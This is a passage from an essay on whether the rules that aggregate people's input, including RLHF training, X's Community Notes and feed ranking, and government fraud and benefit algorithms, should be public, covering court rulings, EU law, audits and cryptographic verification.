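*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether AI training could work this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers they would rate highly. When people's preferences differ, each person has a reason to exaggerate or lie to pull the model towards their own. The paper shows that existing training methods are not strategyproof, and that a single person who misreports their preferences can make the model substantially worse for the group.

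They also prove that any fully strategyproof training method must, in the worst case, perform *k* times worse than the best possible model, where *k* is the number of people. With ten people, it might achieve only a tenth of the possible benefit. Such a loss could arise if a developer picked one of the ten and followed only that person's preferences. The chosen person would have no reason to lie, but if all ten wanted different things, the other nine would get nothing.

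Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, so people may still gain a little by lying. It takes a median across people and makes cautious estimates where there is little feedback. As the number of people and the amount of feedback grow, the model approaches the best possible one, if the feedback covers a wide enough range of the model's behaviour. A large public process might therefore lose little accuracy by making its training rule safe to publish, while a small panel could lose more.

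A strategyproof rule still does not protect against fake accounts, because it limits only what one participant can gain with one report. In the library example, the person who wants 7 hours could open two more accounts and report 10 from each. The seven reports would be 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 10 and 10, and the median would be 7.

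## Do the people bound by a rule have a claim to see it?

Suppose the town's secret voting rule always picked the proposal that residents would have chosen after a month of discussion. A resident whose proposal failed could still object that the town wouldn't tell her what it had done with her vote. Evidence about accuracy, like that from the Kenyan experiment, does not address her objection, because she isn't complaining that the rule makes mistakes.

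### The argument from publicity

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not make the principle behind it public. He reasoned that if a plan works only while its principle stays secret, because everyone would otherwise resist it, the resistance must come from the plan's injustice.

An operator that secretly counted its advertisers' ratings twice would fail this test. A spam filter's secret weights are a less clear case. Publishing them would also defeat their purpose, but only spammers would gain, and most users would probably agree to the secrecy if asked. The operator can also admit that it keeps the weights secret, as Google did when Elizabeth Reid told a court that fighting spam depends on obscurity. The political theorist Dennis Thompson requires such openness in *Democratic Secrecy*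 (1999), where he argues that a democracy may keep a policy secret only if the decision to do so is itself open to public debate.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice must be public. In his theory, the people who choose a society's principles assume that everyone will know them. When an institution's rules are public, each member knows what the rules require of everyone, and knows that the others know it too. People can then plan around the rules and hold the institution to them. For example, a Community Notes contributor whose note disappears can look up the threshold and check whether the note fell below it.

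Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economy, so how far his argument applies to a website is debatable. The argument seems stronger when the rule is harder to escape. A reader who dislikes X's rule can close the app, but someone whose post carries a misleading note can't remove it by declining to take part, and a poor family that needs help with its electricity bill may have nowhere else to apply.

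The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it may sometimes be right to do, or recommend in private, what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Bernard Williams called this opposite of publicity "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under it, a small elite knows the real principles, while everyone else lives by simpler ones that the elite finds useful. If Google meant its statements about its search signals to mislead spammers, they come uncomfortably close to this, because honest website owners had to rely on them too.

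### The reply: the rule can be public and the policing secret

Meir Dan-Cohen, a legal theorist, drew a distinction in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) that helps to defend some secrecy. Conduct rules tell the public how to behave, and decision rules tell officials how to respond. He imagined a society in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms and hear only their own rules. The public hears that theft is a crime, while judges also hear that they should excuse someone who stole under a serious threat. If the public knew about the excuse, some people might give in to threats too easily or pretend that someone had threatened them.

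The American tax authority does something a little like this. It publishes the rules on what people owe but keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. Few people would say taxpayers have a right to know how much income they can hide before the formula flags their return.

An operator can justify keeping its abuse defences secret in the same way. "One person, one account" is a conduct rule, and people who obey it don't need to know how the operator catches those who break it.

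The aggregation rule is harder to classify. X's program uses the threshold of 0.40 to determine when to show a note, and contributors can rate honestly without knowing it, so the threshold is a decision rule by Dan-Cohen's definition. This suggests that X could hide it. But the threshold also determines what effect a rating has. A voter who didn't know that both districts had to approve the library's Sunday opening would know how to behave, but not what she was taking part in. It seems better, then, to distinguish the standard that settles the outcome from the clues the operator uses to catch cheats. The argument from publicity applies most strongly to the standard.

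Hidden clues can still change the standard in practice. Suppose the town's filter removes votes from accounts that registered within the same hour and gave the same answers. This would catch a forger, but it would also remove the votes of thirty church members who signed up together after a service, although no published rule excluded them.

### A secret fraud detector in the Netherlands

A Dutch case tested whether a government can keep its detection methods secret. The government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for possible benefit, allowance and tax fraud. SyRI linked records from several public bodies, using up to 17 broad categories of personal data. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable signs, and produced a possible match when the total reached a cut-off. An analysis unit then checked the matches and decided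 which to report to the authorities. A report could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing.

The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs decided in 2017 to keep the fraud risk models secret, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. A year later the political party D66 drafted a motion to have the algorithms published or, if that was impossible, technically audited. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary responsible, advised strongly against it, warning that potential offenders could adapt their behaviour, and D66 dropped the motion. AlgorithmWatch objects that many of the factors were already known or easy to guess, and that low water use, one supposed sign of fraud, can have innocent causes such as a broken meter.

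The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and several other groups took the State to court. The State again refused to disclose the model, saying that citizens could then adjust their conduct. It said that SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The Hague District Court (2020) replied that it could not assess this description because the State had given it no objectively verifiable information.

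The judges ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent and verifiable enough. They did not deny that people might adapt, and they accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion into private life. They cited undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud.

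One reason was that someone with a risk report against them could hardly contest it without knowing how the model worked. Another was the risk of discrimination. The State had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and nobody outside could check whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The judges also objected to the large amount of data used and to the lack of independent review before each project.

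The ruling does not establish a right to see every fraud model. The Hague District Court objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", which leaves open whether a secret model with strong independent review would be lawful. The court also declined to order the State to disclose the model, and noted that an administrative court could handle such a request. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the State did not appeal.

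The distinction between a rule and its policing therefore still holds, but the State cannot expect people to trust its description of the policing. If SyRI was as simple as the State said, secrecy prevented the State from proving this to the judges.

### A secret translation of a Spanish law

In Spain, the dispute was over the standard itself. A program called BOSCO checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The electricity company enters an applicant's details and the program returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. The program doesn't show rejected applicants which requirement they failed.

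Parliament and the government had published the requirements, and BOSCO was supposed to translate them faithfully into code. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, said that the program wrongly rejected widows and made large families give a form of consent that the requirements did not mention. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people who might be eligible were getting the discount. Civio blamed the complicated application process as well as the software, so the gap does not show how many people the program rejected by mistake.

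Civio asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code, and two lower courts agreed. A senior government IT official had argued that an attacker could study the code to find an unknown flaw, and might then get into the databases unnoticed and read about applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence. The National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

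In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those decisions. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) accepts that disclosure carries a security risk, but the judges found the argument too general. If a risk common to all programs were enough to justify secrecy, citizens could never see the source code of a public one. The law requires a court to weigh the risk against the public interest in each case, which the lower courts had not done.

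The judges also thought openness could make a program safer. Officials who expect scrutiny have a reason to write code more carefully, and independent readers can find flaws that the programmers missed. The judges cited Radar COVID, a Spanish contact-tracing app whose code was public although it handled sensitive information. They did not accept hiding code as a general principle of computer security, much as Kerckhoffs rejected secret cipher designs.

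Several features of BOSCO strengthened Civio's case:

- The program decided whether people received a social benefit but gave no reasons.
- A single mistake in the code could affect every similar application.
- Spain had no independent authority that checked such programs.

Civio had offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision, but the judges granted access to the source code without that limit. They held that the ministry's description of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the law.

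Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* calls the ruling a key precedent. It probably is for programs that apply public law, but the order gives the code to Civio and doesn't require the ministry to publish it. In discussing the State's copyright, the judges suggested that a confidentiality agreement or a ban on redistribution could limit any harm.

They also didn't have to decide what to do if disclosure would help people cheat. BOSCO is connected to tax and social security records, which an applicant can't easily falsify. The Colombian poverty score relied on interview answers that officials could invent, and a court would find it harder to order the release of that kind of formula.

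### What European law requires of companies

The SyRI and BOSCO rulings concerned governments. People who want to see a company's rule have weaker rights, though EU law gives them some.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to online platforms that use recommender systems, which choose or rank what users see. Platforms must explain the "main parameters" of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and any options users have for changing the parameters.

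A separate law, known as the platform-to-business regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, 2019), covers rankings on online marketplaces and search engines. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the regulation's ranking rules exist to protect businesses, whereas Article 27 mainly protects consumers. Under the regulation, for instance, a hotel can learn what affects its position on a booking site.

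This regulation has an explicit exception to prevent gaming. Search Engine Land's *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings* quotes the provision, under which companies don't have to disclose their algorithms or any information that would, "with reasonable certainty", allow someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. The European Commission's guidelines, reposted by Mehmet Bedii Kaya, confirm that companies can keep the detailed workings of their rankings secret.

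The regulation is still in force, but according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission has proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify digital law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position would repeal only parts of the regulation, and negotiations cannot start until the Parliament adopts its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Repeal also faces a practical obstacle because the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation to define services such as search engines, according to Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026).

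People affected by an automated decision may also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Tribunal Supremo distinguished the GDPR's requirement to explain the logic of such decisions from a duty to hand over source code.

| Source of the claim | Who can use it | What they can see | What can usually stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users of a platform | The main parameters, in words | Code and exact weights |
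| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Businesses and websites in a ranking | The main parameters and why some matter more | Algorithms, and details that would enable manipulation |
| GDPR | People subject to certain automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic | Source code |
| BOSCO ruling | Civio | The source code | Applicants' personal data |

European law mostly requires companies to describe the rule in words. A description helps people understand what a system is for, but it doesn't let them check individual results. For instance, a plain-language summary of Community Notes would be very unlikely to mention that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score.

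### Does openness make people trust a rule?

Evidence is mixed on whether transparency wins people's trust, as operators often hope it will. Most of it is about explanations of decisions, and little is about published code.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec tested a real aggregation rule in an online course where students graded each other's work and an algorithm combined the grades, correcting for biased and inaccurate graders. One group of students saw only their final grade, a second also saw an explanation of how the algorithm had adjusted it, and a third saw the final grade, the explanation and the original grades from their peers.

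Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system equally, however much information they were given. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation. But if they also saw the original grades, their trust fell again. Perhaps they noticed how much their graders disagreed, or thought that the adjustment had lowered their grade.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested separately how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision affect trust. Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspected case of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible, though the effects of transparency differed between the two scenarios. These results suggest that an operator can't rely on publishing its code to reassure users.

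Secrecy during a decision may do little harm to trust if a good explanation follows. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues, in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), asked people to judge descriptions of decision-making in schools. Decision-makers who met in private could gain legitimacy by carefully justifying the result afterwards. An open process gained more legitimacy only when the participants behaved much like ideal democratic deliberators.

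X publishes the Community Notes code, but the best-known study of the notes does not test whether this openness builds trust. In *Community Notes Increase Trust in Social Media Fact-Checking* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. Misleading posts carried either a simple warning or a note explaining what was wrong. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more, and the researchers attributed this mainly to the explanations in the notes. They did not compare a system that publishes its algorithm with one that hides it. To test the effect of open code on trust, researchers would have to show everyone the same notes and vary only whether participants learned that outsiders could check how X had chosen them.

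Trust is a poor measure of whether people should be able to see a rule. If the town's published code revealed that votes from the south counted half as much as votes from the north, southerners would trust the town less, and they would be right to. A persuasive explanation of the same biased rule could make them trust it more. These experiments did not measure the main value of published code, which is that a few experts can find such problems and tell everyone else.

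### When the operator is the one gaming the rule

SyRI's defenders worried about dishonest citizens and BOSCO's about hackers. The operator can manipulate a result more easily than either, because it can change the rule without needing fake accounts or stolen passwords.

X has given people some reason to worry about this. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that engineers at the company, then called Twitter, had increased the ranking of Elon Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of his posts got less attention than one by President Biden. The ranking code was secret, and the public learned of the change because employees talked to journalists. The company published part of the code the following month, and readers soon found a label that identified Musk's posts. The company said it used the label only to gather statistics, and removed it.

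Two years later, Musk complained that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes and promised to fix it. The promise was awkward because he owned the fact-checking system and was speaking during a dispute over notes about President Zelensky. Outsiders might call the same change a repair or censorship, depending on which notes it removed.

X introduced a wider check for coordination in May 2025. This could be the promised fix, but the timing is the only evidence for a connection. The check targets coordination in general, not the groups Musk had blamed. Critics can run the public code with and without the check to see which notes it affects.

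A secret change would be riskier for X than for Meta, because outsiders can recalculate X's results. Well after Musk's promise, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues did this, and the one oddity they found near the threshold followed from X's documented rules. That is some evidence against secret tampering with the scores, although they were not looking for political interference.

An owner could also interfere in ways that a recalculation would miss, such as deleting ratings before X publishes them or expelling contributors whose judgements are inconvenient. And unless X can prove that it runs the published code, it might be running something different.

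Publication doesn't stop an owner from making an unfair change openly. Kant noticed this weakness in his own publicity test, because a ruler with enough power has no need to hide his principles. X could announce that notes on Musk's posts now need a score of 0.90, more than twice the normal threshold. Contributors would know what had changed but could do little except protest or leave.

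## Can some parts stay secret while the rule is public and checkable?

An operator can publish the rule that determines the outcome and still hide how it catches cheats. X has tried something like this with the code that selects and orders the posts in each user's "For You" feed. This ranking is also an aggregation rule, because it learns from what millions of people have liked, answered, blocked or reported. X has published hundreds of thousands of lines of this code, but outsiders can check much less of the result than they can with Community Notes.

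### X's feed code from 2023 to May 2026

When Twitter, now X, first published ranking code on 31 March 2023, Elon Musk promised that any interested person would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The company also disclosed that a reply counted as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted as much as 150.

Outsiders still lacked the trained models, the data and many of the settings, as Bekavac and Mayer recount in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). The public code also fell behind the live algorithm, which Musk had said would change every 24 to 48 hours. By the end of 2025, the public code had received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025.

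Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version by starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back through the code. In 13 places, the decision depended on something X had not released. For example, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, and X set the real values elsewhere. X could also switch on a feature that used its language model, Grok, to attach labels such as "spam" or "low quality" to posts, and filters would act on some of those labels. The code showed what happened to a post labelled as spam, but not the criteria for applying the label.

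X had also left unused parts of the 2023 system in its code, including a setting that once let paying users' posts reach strangers without the usual sign of interest from the strangers' contacts. A careless auditor could have accused X of still doing this.

In January 2026 X published its code again, this time for a new system and in a new repository. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise to publish the code within seven days and repeat this every four weeks. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X left out the weights this time "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release "redacted". Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

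The missing model mattered more than it would have in 2023, because a model derived from Grok now did most of the ranking by predicting how each user would react to each post. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argued that X no longer needed to write a political preference into its code, because the model could learn one from the reactions that angry posts attract. This is plausible, but nobody could test it with what X had released.

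The next major release came on 15 May, almost four months later. The release notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describe a small trained model that anyone could download and run. Much of the surrounding code was less usable. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, Roberg found more than sixty settings with names but no values, and a Python file that could not run because someone had deleted half of a condition.

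Roberg thinks the names of X's settings could help competitors even without the values, because they show which settings X considers worth having, and a company with its own users can find good values by experiment. The values are more useful than the names to someone who wants to game the feed, since anyone can guess that X penalises reported posts, but not by how much.

### What X published in August, and what it kept back

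In July Musk promised to release X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review. X would also invite outsiders to verify that the public code matched the code on its servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). On 13 August X published a much larger part of the feed system, though not all of it. In a statement quoted in Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), X said it wanted people to be able to "answer for themselves" whether a platform was limiting their reach.

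*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the new material in detail. An anonymous guide to the code, *What's missing*, lists many of the gaps.

| Part of the system | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The formula and the weight of each reaction | The trained model that predicts reactions on the live site |
| Training | The training code, with artificial data to try it on | The code that builds each user's history of reactions |
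| Spam and rule-breaking | The filters, the names of the labels and much of the code around the classifiers | The classifiers' prompts and several cutoffs, which X replaced with 9.99 |
| Advertising | Some of the code that places ads in the feed | The auction that selects them |

The basic score of a post for a particular reader is:

score = the sum, over all reactions, of weight × predicted probability of that reaction

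A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the post's link to share it 20. Blocking the author has a weight of −31.2 and reporting the post −234. On the day of the release, Ryan Malk warned in a thread that "One report can destroy your entire post". Others calculated that a report cancelled 468 likes.

This was a misreading, and X's engineers added an explanation to the code the next day. The formula multiplies the weights by the chance that this reader will react in that way, not by the number of people who already have. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a large weight. With invented probabilities for two readers of the same post, the calculation looks like this:

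| Reaction | Weight | Chance for reader A | Effect on score | Chance for reader B | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | +0.025 | 5% | +0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | +0.010 | 0.2% | +0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0.004% | −0.009 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| Total | | | +0.026 | | −0.059 |

Reader B might get the higher predicted chance of reporting the post because people with similar habits have reported similar posts. The post's score for Reader A hardly drops. X's engineers also wrote that a report influences the ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so a group that shares a link and reports the post together should achieve little. Publishing this discourages the simple version of the attack, but a determined group can also learn from it that its members need to get the post into their own feeds first.

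X said it withheld the classifiers, which use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that bad actors could not use them to evade the rules or create spam, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *Demoted, but not labelled*, by Onyx Digital Intelligence, quotes a comment in the code that gives the same reason for excluding the prompts: "to reduce gameability of the system".

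Yet the published code around a hidden prompt can also help a spammer. The check for coordinated spam in replies ignores conversations started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also clears a suspect if the person who started the conversation has already replied to them. A spammer who knows this may not need the prompt. X also published the settings of a boost for new posts by small accounts, which might help someone who controls hundreds of them.

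The same openness exposed a questionable policy. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that X exempts government accounts and accounts with high internal reputation scores from the label for spam replies. The program can still set the ranking score of their replies to zero. X's new "Under the Hood" page shows users the labels on their posts, so an exempt account could apparently lose reach without seeing any sign of it there. No one outside X knows how often this happens, but critics can now ask X about the specific line of code.

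### What outsiders could run, and what they could not confirm

X gave some researchers the August code in advance, and they trained and ran its scoring system themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, also stressed that outsiders can run the ranker, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

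People outside X can run the released code only with artificial data or a small demonstration model. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* points out that without the production model, they cannot verify that the code behaves like the live system. The release therefore still fails the test that Musk set in 2023.

Releasing the production model would not let outsiders check the feed either. With Community Notes, an outsider can compute a note's status from public ratings and compare it with the status on the site. A feed is different for every user and depends on private histories, so there is no public result to compare with. X could narrow this gap by letting users download the candidate posts, predicted probabilities and final scores behind one of their own feeds.

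"Under the Hood" offers much less than that. Engadget's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026) reports that X improved it in September, so that it also shows when the company has limited a post's visibility to comply with local law, and which country was involved. The public code contains an example of such a restriction, which Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications* describes as a filter for the 2026 Brazilian elections. It keeps posts by accounts reported to the country's electoral court out of the "For You" feeds of people who don't follow those accounts.

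The most visible response to each release was advice on how to become popular. One post about the January code had more than 350,000 views, although Thickstun said that people offering such tips "can't possibly draw those conclusions" from what X had released. Two weeks after the August release, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, told musicians to put Spotify links in the first reply, saying that the algorithm penalises links in the main post. The weights that Antipov reports include no such penalty, and give a small positive weight to the chance that a reader opens an external link. The advice could still be right, because the hidden model may have learned to rank such posts lower, but the published weights don't support it. The spread of these guides also doesn't show that anyone successfully gamed the feed.

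The August weights may already be out of date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that Musk later described new models that predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. X did not say how much these predictions would count or whether the models were already running for all users.

X does not appear to have announced the outside check of its servers that Musk promised in July. The researchers' test before the August release could not replace that check, because it showed only that the code works and not that X uses it. A company's published version can differ from the one it uses even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a passage in Grok's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison found that this passage had never appeared in the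 instructions xAI published. He attributed the gap to xAI's habit of updating the public copy by hand, and recommended that it publish every change automatically.

### Hidden detection on Wikipedia and in the tax office

Wikipedia's edit filters are programs that check an edit when someone tries to save it. A filter can tag the edit, warn the editor or block the change. Under the English Wikipedia's policy, filters should be public by default, and volunteers may hide one only where necessary, for example when a persistent vandal could read it and find a way round it. A hidden filter still has a short public description of what it targets. Trusted volunteers can read the whole filter, and an editor whose change it wrongly blocks can report the mistake.

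X withheld all its prompts for one general reason, whereas Wikipedia's policy requires a reason for each hidden filter. The people who can inspect those filters don't work for the organisation that runs Wikipedia.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a secret formula to score each tax return. The score, known as the DIF score, estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax due. Staff then examine high-scoring returns and decide which to audit. In 1981, after Susan and Philip Long had sued for the audit data behind such formulas, Congress let the IRS withhold its selection standards if disclosure would "seriously impair" enforcement.

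The secrecy is easier to defend because the formula only prompts an audit and doesn't set anyone's tax bill. Officials have to apply the public tax code in the audit, and a taxpayer who disagrees with the result can go to court. In X's spam check for replies, a classifier with a secret prompt can reduce a reply's ranking score to zero, and no official then has to apply a public standard.

Secret selection can still be unfair, since an audit is a burden even for someone who owes nothing. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the difference arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low earners, whom the IRS selected using a system other than the DIF score. Tax returns do not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.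 They needed confidential tax records to find the pattern, which taxpayers could not have discovered from the published tax rules alone.

### Delays and random samples

The simplest way to combine secrecy with later checking is to delay publication. If the town in the library example hides its running count until voting closes, the northern campaigner can't find out that ten more southern votes would be enough. Afterwards the town can publish everything. But honest people then learn of a mistake only after the decision, so the town should allow time for objections before it changes the library's hours.

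Delaying the data's release protects a single decision better than it protects a rule that the town will use again. If the January data shows which fake votes the filter missed, a forger can copy those votes in February. Attackers may also be able to predict the missing information, as Selvam and colleagues did when they estimated the positions of new notes from their wording.

An operator can instead leave part of the decision to chance. Suppose 10,000 people answer a town's survey, and the town then draws 400 of them at random and counts only their answers. Like a cryptographic key, the sample is unpredictable and easy to replace. After the draw, the town can publish the list so that outsiders can check the count.

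However, drawing a sample doesn't by itself reduce the share of fake accounts. If 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts are fake, about 40 of the 400 in the sample will be too. But the town can afford to check 400 people carefully. If each check cost $10, it would spend $4,000 instead of $100,000. Population sampling in Community Notes helps in a different way, by preventing attackers from sending all their accounts to one note.

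Sampling makes the result less precise. With 400 answers and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the town could not tell 52% support from 48%. The other 9,600 people might also resent that their answers weren't counted. The town could avoid both problems by counting all the answers and using the checked sample only as a test. If the two results differed by much more than chance would explain, it would investigate.

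A dishonest operator could keep drawing samples until it found one it liked. To prevent this, the town should fix the list of participants first and then choose the random numbers in public. Colorado does this when it audits elections. Officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting, and a program turns the result into a list of ballots to inspect. Anyone with the dice results can run the program and get the same list.

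### Auditors who can see the secret

Some secrets have to last longer than one vote, such as the prompt an operator keeps using to filter spam. The operator can show the prompt to a few auditors who promise not to publish it. The auditors can then look for unfair rules without telling spammers what to avoid.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public platform data, which may include code. Bekavac and Mayer suggest requesting what they found missing from X's code, such as the definitions of Grok's labels and the real ranking weights. They also warn that auditors can't tell which parts are active just by reading code, so auditors need evidence from the running system. For instance, an auditor might pick a hundred feeds that X served the day before and ask the company to reproduce them from its records.

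The public has to trust the auditors, and an operator that chooses them can choose friendly ones. It can also limit what they publish, or show them a version that it replaces the following week. Appointing auditors independently and giving them regular access would help. Each added auditor is another person who might leak the secret, which was Kerckhoffs's objection to secret designs. A smaller group reduces that risk but is more likely to miss something.

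### Proving something about a rule without showing it

A cryptographic commitment lets an operator fix a rule now and reveal it later. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The town could write down how its filter detects fake votes, publish the fingerprint before voting opens, and publish the file afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that the town had not invented the filter after seeing who was winning.

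A short secret can be guessed from its fingerprint. For example, if the file contained only a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, an attacker could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible values and see which matched. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this.

Once the town reveals the filter, forgers can study it, so the town may need a new one for the next vote. The town might also refuse to reveal the filter, which would look suspicious but prove nothing. The fingerprint also doesn't show that the town applied the filter correctly. To check that, outsiders need both the filter file and the votes so they can repeat the count.

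An operator who never wants to reveal the rule can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. She hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers she is convinced, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

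The town could use the mathematical version to prove that the announced result comes from running the filter that matches one published fingerprint on the votes that match another. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the filter or the votes. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed combining commitments with such proofs to show that an authority had applied the same secret procedure to everyone. In 2023 Daniel Kang and colleagues suggested that Twitter use this kind of proof for its feed. Twitter would commit to its ranking model and prove that it had used that model, which would address the doubt about whether its servers run the stated system.

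Producing a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. That hardly matters when counting 100 votes, but it is a serious obstacle for a large model that ranks feeds for hundreds of millions of people. A feed operator might produce proofs for only a random sample of its rankings, chosen after it had served them.

The proof also covers only the statement the operator chose to prove. If the secret rule counted southern votes at half weight, the town could still produce a valid proof that it had followed the rule. Outsiders would have to demand a further proof that every vote had the same weight, so they would need to know which kinds of unfairness to ask about. Someone reading published code, by contrast, may notice a problem that nobody had thought of. A proof about the calculation also cannot show that the voters were real.

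### Why individual votes need separate treatment

Many audits are easiest if the operator publishes every vote, but this can help people buy votes by giving them evidence that sellers kept the bargain. With a secret ballot, a voter can take the money, vote as she likes and lie about it. In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994), Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced the term "receipt-free" for voting systems in which voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to.

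Removing names from the published answers does not prevent people from selling their votes. Suppose an online consultation asks people to agree with, disagree with or pass on 20 statements, and publishes each person's answers under a random number. Someone who wants support for one statement can offer people money to agree with it and tell each of them how to answer the other 19. There are 3¹⁹, or about 1.16 billion, ways to answer those 19, so each person can be given a different pattern. The buyer then looks for the patterns in the published file and pays those who complied. The scheme also adds meaningless answers to the results for the other statements.

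The Community Notes files create a similar risk. A contributor's rating history is usually long enough to be unique, so contributors could show a buyer which record is theirs and prove that they rated a particular note as promised. The Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to vote against a note relied on their goodwill, but a campaign that paid people could use the public ratings to check how they had voted.

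For a simple majority count, the operator can avoid most of this by publishing the answers to each statement separately and in random order. Outsiders can still recount them, but nobody can follow one person from statement to statement. This doesn't work for bridging, because outsiders need each rater's linked ratings to rerun the model. The operator could share these only with vetted auditors, but then the public couldn't repeat the calculation.

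Cryptography can also keep individual votes secret while letting the public check the total. In some systems, voters submit encrypted ballots and receive a code that lets them confirm that their ballot is on the public list. The operator then proves that the total is correct without publicly decrypting individual ballots. But a voter who keeps the random numbers used for the encryption may be able to prove to someone else how they voted. Helios, an online voting system that Ben Adida introduced in 2008, was therefore meant for elections with little risk of coercion.

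Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a voting system in 2019 that is designed to resist bribery. Voters can secretly replace a vote, so a voter who shows a buyer the original can't prove that it counted. A coordinator processes the encrypted votes and replacements, then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the result follows from them. The coordinator can't falsify the count undetected, but it can read every vote, so voters have to trust it not to help a buyer.

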